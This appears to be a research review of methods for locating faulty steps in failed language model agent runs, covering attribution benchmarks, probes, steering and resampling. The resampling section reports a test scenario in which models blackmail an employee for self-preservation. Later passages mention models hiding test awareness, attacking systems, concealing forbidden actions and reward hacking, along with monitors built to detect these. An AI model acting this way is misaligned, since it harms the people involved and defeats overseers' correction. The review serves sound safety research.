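For language model agents, researchers have mostly used the log of the run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that attribution works for classifiers but can't diagnose a failed run. They trained two classifiers to tell computing jobs from other jobs by the text of the advertisement. They then changed the text slightly and checked whether attribution still ranked the words the same way. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

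In the paper's test on agents, GPT-5 read logs from an airline customer-service benchmark and flagged violations in six categories, without knowing which runs had succeeded. One category was inconsistent state tracking, where the agent loses track of facts such as which booking it is changing. GPT-5 flagged this in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, though elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. On a second benchmark, which used web tasks, state-tracking problems were no more common in failed runs than in successful ones, but only two runs succeeded.

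The comparison between attribution and log checks is unfair to attribution. To apply attribution to the agents, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to six yes-or-no labels, one per category, and trained a model to predict success from them. Attribution then scored the categories across all runs. It could not have located a faulty step because its input contained no steps. A fairer comparison would have used the method of Qian and colleagues, which scores each component of an agent's history. The 0.86 also measures whether attributions are stable, not whether they are correct, and the study did not compare GPT-5's flags with known faulty steps. It does show that log checks can reveal what tends to go wrong in an agent's runs.

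### Naming the faulty step

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether a method can find the decisive step in a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language model agents, and people marked the decisive step in each. The 126 runs by automatically generated teams average about 9 steps, and the 58 by hand-built teams average about 29.

Rafi and colleagues use a language model to investigate failures. Before it receives the intermediate steps, the model describes how the task should go and what might go wrong. It then picks out suspicious steps and labels how they relate, such as whether a later one builds on an earlier one or corrects it. It discards steps whose effects the agent corrected or never used, and assesses whether correcting any of the remaining steps would have produced the right answer. At best, the method identified 46.0% of steps exactly in the short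 runs and 29.1% in the long ones, with different underlying models.

Several newer results appeared in autumn 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent frontier models to identify the faulty step. Jin and colleagues, and Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, had an open-weight model read the log and looked for the faulty step in the model's internal activity instead of its answer.

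| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The rows use different subsets of the benchmark. The figures for the two frontier models come from only 63 short and 28 long runs, so a single long run shifts a long-run score by 3.6 percentage points. Differences of a few points mean little, but every method misses the marked step in about half of the short runs and nearly two thirds of the long ones.

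Deng and colleagues report 52.7% for both kinds of run combined, whereas the best figures of Rafi and colleagues would combine to about 41%. Deng and colleagues' method traces how information passes between steps. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The method correctly traced the error to step 16, since the table retrieved at step 12 did contain the film.

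Reported scores are much higher on errors that researchers planted themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to rank the steps of a run by the words and character sequences in them. It found 90.9% of planted errors in a benchmark of 6,257 runs, but only 27.1% of errors in 218 runs that had failed naturally. Part of the gap may be because the model had fewer natural failures to train on. But it still found 86.8% of the planted errors when the researchers hid the words that carry the content, so planting an error seems to leave traces that have little to do with the mistake itself. On runs from agent frameworks it had not trained on, the model found 49.0% of planted errors, about the same as the 49.4% found by always choosing the last step. High scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose real failures.

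Runs with several causes are even harder to trace. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 runs from telecommunications work in which a user had complained, and marked one or more causes in each. Their method found at least one of the causes in 47% of runs, but on average only about a fifth of the steps it identified as causes were correct.

### Probing the model that judges

In their October 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues investigated why language models are poor at this task. They had small open-weight models read the logs and trained a linear probe to recognise the faulty step from the models' internal activity at the end of each step. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best method of asking the model directly found 14.3% of faulty steps in the short runs, and the probe found 47.6%. In the long runs, they found 7.1% and 28.6% respectively.

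They suspected that the model locates the error but fails to pass the location on to its answer. To test this, they looked for attention heads that usually attend most to the faulty step and other heads that contribute most to the step number the model writes. They then took a vote among the first group and added the winning step's direction to the output of the second group. This raised the model's accuracy to 30.2% in the short runs and 10.7% in the long ones.

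The intervention shows that some information in the activity can improve the answer. However, Zheng and colleagues used labelled runs to train the probe and choose the first group of heads, while giving no labels to the model they asked directly. A probe can learn what annotators tend to mark. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' word-based model found 37.5% of the marked steps, not far below the 37% to 48% that the probes found in the short runs. Much of what the probes detect might therefore be wording.

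Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues address a different difficulty, which they call downstream contamination. One wrong click may take a browser to an irrelevant page, and the failed attempts to get back can look worse than the click. They give each step i a score S for how unusual the reading model's activity is there, then add a share of the scores of later steps:

new score(i) = S(i) + γ · Σ w(i, t) S(t) / Σ w(i, t)

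The sums run over all later steps t. The weight w(i, t) is the share of step t's attention that goes to step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. A harmless-looking click can get a high score because the steps that depend on it look bad.

All of this concerns the model that reads the log, which in these experiments was generally not the model that made the mistake. The reading model's activity may help find the faulty step, but explaining why the agent took that step requires studying the agent's own network.

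### Rerunning from every sentence

None of these methods checks whether a correction would have changed the outcome. Resampling comes close. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) apply it to the written reasoning of language models by cutting the text off at a chosen sentence and letting the model write the rest again.

They used a well-known test scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee about an affair, apparently to protect itself. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and reran the model 100 times from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is then

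importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place. Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in its place during a rerun, and p(A′) covers only reruns in which it differs in meaning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p · ln(p / q)

For example, suppose there are only two outcomes and the model blackmails 60% of the time with a sentence in place. The sentence's importance is 0.18 if the blackmail rate falls to 30% without it, and about 0.002 if the rate falls to 57%.

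### When a deleted idea returns

By this measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. One reason is that a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the deletion achieves little. Macar and colleagues therefore delete the idea each time it returns, and call the number of deletions needed to keep it out its resilience. Their second measure of importance counts only reruns in which the idea never reappears:

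importance++(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ differs from Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four deletions. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which in the two-outcome example is a change of two to four percentage points. Rerunning a single sentence 100 times can't distinguish a change that small from chance, so the result is meaningful only as an average over many sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, such as writing to the employee about the affair, were more important.

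Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are probably rationalisations. The result is good evidence that these sentences do little to cause the blackmail, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the scenario might make the model act to protect itself whether or not it writes this down. The result for plans may also be confounded, because a model that is going to blackmail someone will usually write a plan to do so. Keeping only reruns without such a plan may therefore select reruns that would have ended differently anyway.

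The researchers also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from another model or context, changed the rate of blackmail little on average. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. Someone who tested only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning has little influence on the decision. Blurred game screens raise a similar problem.

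### An influence spread over the whole text

Some outcomes have no decisive step, even when researchers can rerun everything. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one selected a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first i sentences of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times.

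The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at a particular sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the answer to one sentence.

Researchers can avoid having to name one by measuring how the chance of an outcome changes at each sentence:

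effect(i) = p(outcome | first i sentences) − p(outcome | first i − 1 sentences)

These effects add up to the total change between the start and the end, just as TD errors do. Xu and colleagues used similar differences to look for their "dopamine neurons". Suppose an agent's chance of success is 60% at the start, 55% after step 10, 15% after step 11 and zero at the end. Step 11 accounts for 40 of the 60 points lost, and the other steps account for the remaining 20. This breakdown can describe both a single fatal mistake and a gradual decline. As with TD errors, something other than the agent can cause a large drop, such as a tool returning bad news.

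### What each method costs and assumes

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Work for one failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging from the log | A complete log | The judge can predict what a correction would have done | From milliseconds for a word-based model to many calls to a large one |
| Reading internal activity | A model with open weights and usually some labelled runs | The signs of a faulty step are the same in new kinds of run | About one pass over the log, once the method is trained |
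| Rerunning | The agent and a way to restore its surroundings | The reruns start from the same situation as the original | Up to thousands of partial runs |

Rerunning tests the agent's own behaviour, but it quickly becomes expensive. Doing 100 reruns from each step of a 50-step run takes 5,000 partial runs, equivalent to about 2,500 full ones. The airline runs in the study by Chaduvula and colleagues cost about 23 cents each, so explaining one failure at that price would cost around $570.

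Some designs take less computation. To study how a model judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues reran it only once from each sentence, but across 500 pieces of reasoning per application, and averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings. This shows which kinds of consideration usually matter, such as calling an applicant overqualified, but not what decided a particular case. For a single failure, researchers could use a method that takes less computation to pick candidate steps, then rerun only from those. On the 126 natural failures from Who&When, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' model ranked highest included the marked one 77.8% of the time. Twenty reruns from each of three steps would take 60 partial runs instead of 5,000.

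Even this is impossible if nobody can restore the agent's surroundings. A game emulator or a copy of a code repository can return to any saved state. But nobody can unsend an email or make a customer forget a conversation, and a live website may change before the rerun, so the runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the step being tested. Replaying recorded responses helps only while the agent makes the same requests, and a successful correction will often lead it to make different ones. A simulated customer or website can respond to new requests, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is. Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by having a language model judge whether a proposed repair would have worked. Their method can be used on almost any log, but it predicts the repair's effect without testing it.

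## What happens when the tools are tried on language model agents at work?

Interpretability tools that work on board games may not work on agents that browse the web or handle customer requests. Such an agent works from thousands of tokens of text that mix instructions, tool descriptions, the current page and a record of earlier steps. Researchers can't use the grid of a board to decide where to look in this text. Much of it also changes at every step, so a signal they find at one step may be gone at the next.

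### Clicking on elements that don't exist

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies most of the standard tools to one common failure. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, working on live websites. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps, and a list of the actions available on the page. The instructions, partly in capitals, were to choose only from that list. The model wrote one sentence of reasoning and then an action with a "selector", the text that identifies a link, button or other element.

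In 300 runs of at most ten steps each, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them named an element that was not in the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not in the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

This failure is convenient to study because a simple program can check every action against the list. Nobody has to judge which step went wrong, so if a tool fails, unreliable labels can't be the reason. A developer could also have the program reject invalid actions, but that would not explain why the model writes them.

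Under the logit lens, the top-ranked words in the late layers settled on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore" in faulty steps. The Chinese word for "search" often came first at layer 24, and the English word replaced it later. In valid steps, the top-ranked words settled on words from the page. The model seems to settle on an action that websites usually offer and to write it whether or not this page offers it. The lens doesn't show why this happens only on some pages.

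### An early warning and a later correction

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to tell faulty steps from valid ones, using the model's activity at the end of the prompt, at the start of the selector field and at the start of the selector's text. They tested the probes on steps from runs not used in training. The best probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.80. The probes at the two later positions did better.

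The early probe may have detected a decision the model had already made, or only conditions in which mistakes are likely. For example, this error is more likely on a page without a search box. The prompt also includes a verdict on each recent step, so a probe could detect that a run is already going badly. Other failure predictors succeeded mostly by recognising hard tasks, and Aghzal and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that reads only the prompt.

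They then steered along the probe's direction:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

h′ = h + αv

Here w is the probe's list of weights, σ is how much each number in the activity varies in the training data, and α sets the strength. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. The table compares the results with those from changing individual components of the network. Its last column shows the result of applying each pair of rates to the agent's original mix of valid and faulty actions.

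| Intervention | Faulty actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Faulty actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.6% |
| Steering at the start of the selector field | 85.4% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| The same, with the action list in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% | 18.4% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% | 26.4% |
| Best change to components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 31.3% |

Steering worked best when the model was already writing the action, well after the first warning. At twice the best strength, it fixed none of the faulty actions and broke 97% of the valid ones. The percentages are consistent with a test on only about 41 faulty actions, of which steering at the best strength would have fixed 35. An action counts as fixed if the new action is in the list, so it may still be a useless click.

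### No component to blame

Earlier researchers had reduced hallucinations in language models by weakening certain feed-forward steps and strengthening attention heads. To test whether a few components were also responsible for the agent's invalid selectors, Aghzal and colleagues took valid steps and disturbed one component at a time, amplifying a layer's feed-forward output tenfold or adding noise to an attention head. Most components had little effect. Some disturbances produced invalid selectors, but these didn't resemble the agent's natural errors. Amplifying layer 15 turned one valid selector into a string beginning "VA R-1000000000", whereas the natural errors are well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Disturbing a component can ruin the output even if that component doesn't cause the usual errors.

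They also tried about 40 combinations. The best one tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of faulty actions. Amplifying the heads in both layers 22 and 27 fixed 5.9% of faulty actions but broke 27.6% of valid ones.

Steering can succeed where these changes fail because many small contributions may add up to a clear direction in the residual stream. Steering along that direction changes the decision without showing which components produced the direction.

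The researchers had similar trouble finding the responsible part of the input. For steps in which the model had written "Search", they added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The average probability of "Search" was about 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.33 with noise on the action list, so the list strongly affects the choice. Restoring the original activity at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.36, but this is the network's last layer, so restoring it nearly reproduces the original output.

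Knowing that the list matters doesn't show which of its properties leads to the error. In a standard factual test, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, so the cause is clear. Nobody knows what the equivalent replacement would be in a list of links and buttons. The agent also doesn't always depend on the list. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same element before, so it could copy its name from the history when noise covered the list.

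### Why two runs can't be matched

Activation patching requires closely matched inputs, but valid and faulty steps come from different websites, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues therefore tried to create matched pairs. They took a first step in which the agent had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list and ran the agent again. The agent wrote a faulty action in only 38% of cases. In the rest, it chose another listed action, so there was no error to compare with the original valid step.

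The two runs then diverged. Suppose the original agent clicks "Shop" and the one without that option clicks a link to car reviews. The website sends them different pages, so their next prompts contain different page text, available actions and records of what the agent just did. One step after the deletion, the word overlap between the two pages was 0.52 (shared words divided by all words on either page). The two agents chose the same action 28% of the time at that step and 22% at the next.

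Patching only makes sense if the same position plays the same role in both prompts. After one click, token 3,000 may belong to a menu in one prompt and to a customer review in the other. Copying its activity would combine differences in the page, the options and the history, so a change in the next action could come from any of them.

The first step is more promising than Aghzal and colleagues allow. In the 38% of cases, two prompts differ in one list entry, and one leads to a valid action while the other leads to a faulty one. Researchers could keep only these pairs and swap the entry for another of the same length so that the positions line up. Any finding would apply only to these selected cases and to a single step, but it might show what in the list triggers the error.

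### Features from ordinary text

Aghzal and colleagues also applied a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on text. It has 131,072 features, of which 64 are active for each token. They compared how strongly each feature activated in faulty and valid steps. The ten features with the largest differences mostly promoted words unrelated to the error. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that autoencoders trained on text lack features for things that arise when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal or committing to a strategy.

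This test is limited because it used one autoencoder on the last layer, where activity mainly determines the next word. Features that describe the agent's situation may be easier to find in the middle of the network, and steering worked best at layer 17.

The change of format is better evidence that the tools depend on familiar inputs. The researchers changed the action list from the data format JSON to a numbered list of the same actions. The probes became much less accurate, and steering fixed 58.1% of errors, down from 85.4%. The direction therefore partly reflects how the developer writes the list, much as the factuality direction in Gemma depended on the conversation. A developer who reformatted the prompt could weaken a safeguard without noticing.

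### Whether to call a tool

Researchers have had more success with narrower decisions. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model chooses between calling a tool and answering in text. When Qwen3-8B's written reasoning is turned off, its first token shows the decision, because a tool call begins with a special marker.

They solved the matching problem by changing a single verb. "Write this function" usually leads to a tool call, and "discuss this function" to a text answer, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed the decision, used 300 to find a direction and held back 200. At layer 24 and the last position of the prompt, they averaged the difference in activity:

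μ = average of [ h(execution verb) − h(analysis verb) ]

Adding the vector μ produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented the tool call on every "write" prompt. With its length adjusted, the same vector also worked on every pair of prompts about web searches, database queries and emails.

These are single-turn prompts, chosen because one word determines the decision. Gong and colleagues therefore tested μ in multi-turn customer-service runs as well, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting μ prevented 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a tool call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The direction still affects decisions in multi-turn runs, but much less reliably than in the single-turn prompts. The test measured only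 the next decision, not the rest of the run.

Gong and colleagues also partly explained the decision. The instructions for formatting a tool call make a call likely by default. The average probability of a call was 85% with a neutral request and 0.4% with an analysis verb. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress the default, while verbs such as "write" have little effect on it. A search only for what makes the model call a tool would have missed this suppression. As in the web agent, the simple direction had a complex origin, since reproducing the decision accurately from components required computation spread across the network.

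### Which earlier calls a step depends on

An agent often needs the result of one tool call to make another. It may look up a customer's ID and then use it to find an order. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, looked for these dependencies in 105 full runs of Qwen3-32B as a shop's customer-service agent. They counted a later call as dependent on an earlier one if its arguments contained at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output. By this measure, 286 of 1,129 pairs of calls were dependent.

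A linear probe reading the network's activity at the end of both calls reached an AUROC of 0.869 on held-out runs. Much of that score requires no access to the network, since the order of the calls alone gives 0.792, and a decoder using order, tool names and overlapping text gives 0.830. The probe also reads the later call after the agent has written it, so it detects an existing link rather than predicting one.

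To find out what the probe responds to, Sun and Kazakov changed one tool result per run and let the agent continue. Swapping an ID for another valid one hardly affected the links the probe decoded, while replacing a whole result with an empty one changed them in about half the runs. The signal therefore seems to represent which call feeds which, more than the values passed between them. However, only 32 of 120 swaps involved an ID that a later call would have used.

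Patching in activity from another run at the earlier call shifted the probe's reading at a later point, but the agent still made the same tool call. Information about the links spreads through the network, but there is no evidence yet that the agent acts on it.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) aim to build a monitor that reads an agent's internal activity before each action. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B on logged runs, cut off at each decision, and trained probes on features from existing sparse autoencoders. One probe estimates whether the step needs a tool, and another estimates whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk. The signal for needing a tool was stronger and more stable than the signal for risk. Probes trained on the raw activity predicted better, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder's features because a reviewer can see which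 ones set off a warning. They measured how the probe's output changed when they set the most important features to zero, but they did not test whether those features influence the agent.

| Study | Material | Effect on what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Aghzal and colleagues | Single steps from live runs | Fixed up to 85.4% of faulty actions |
| Gong and colleagues | Single-turn prompts | Changed every decision in both directions |
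| Gong and colleagues | Single decisions inside multi-turn runs | Prevented 36.7% of calls, produced 70.0% |
| Sun and Kazakov | Pairs of calls from full runs | None on the tool call |
| Tatsat and Shater | Single steps from logged runs | Not tested |

### Translating activity into text

All these probes require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's interpretability team has been working on tools that avoid this by turning activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activity vector h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector:

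text = verbaliser(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(text)

Training by reward reduces the difference between ĥ and h. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so training rewards the verbaliser for including it. The method needs no labels, matched runs or list of suspect components.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the method's descriptions did better than those without. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description could help the reconstructor and still mislead a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases by other methods. Each description covers one activity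 vector, so anyone monitoring a long run has to choose which of many thousands of vectors to translate.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading what a model writes may become less useful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

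Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes other monitors, which use probes to detect in real time when a model games its scoring, though Goodfire also sells interpretability software. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that researchers still know little about how well many monitoring techniques work.

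### Agents as such, or one small model?

Much of what went wrong with the web agent has little to do with taking many steps. Apart from the experiment that deleted an action, Aghzal and colleagues analysed one step at a time. They couldn't find the components responsible for a single answer to a long prompt, and a chatbot given an equally long prompt might pose the same problem. Gong and colleagues found distributed computation in single-turn prompts too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025. That change suggests that the difficulty isn't confined to agents.

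Better tools may overcome some of the other failures. Kramár and colleagues redesigned how probes combine tokens, which made them work on long prompts without being trained on them. Training on several list formats might make the web agent's probe less sensitive to format, and autoencoders trained on agents' runs might contain the missing features. The model tested is also small and much less capable than the agents that companies now use. Aghzal and colleagues note that even frontier models have named nonexistent elements when allowed only a few kinds of action, but that doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. They argue that agents that write code or control robots present the same difficulties, but their evidence comes from studies of how such agents fail, and they didn't try the tools on them.

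A larger model or a better autoencoder won't make two runs line up again once the agents have taken different actions. Researchers can still compare many runs with an intervention to many runs without it, but they lose the exact match between runs that patching relies on.

That comparison is also the only way to find out whether steering the web agent helps. An agent steered away from a search box that doesn't exist might click "Shop" and find the car, or it might click something irrelevant and name another missing search box on the next page. Both outcomes would count as successes in the 85.4% figure.
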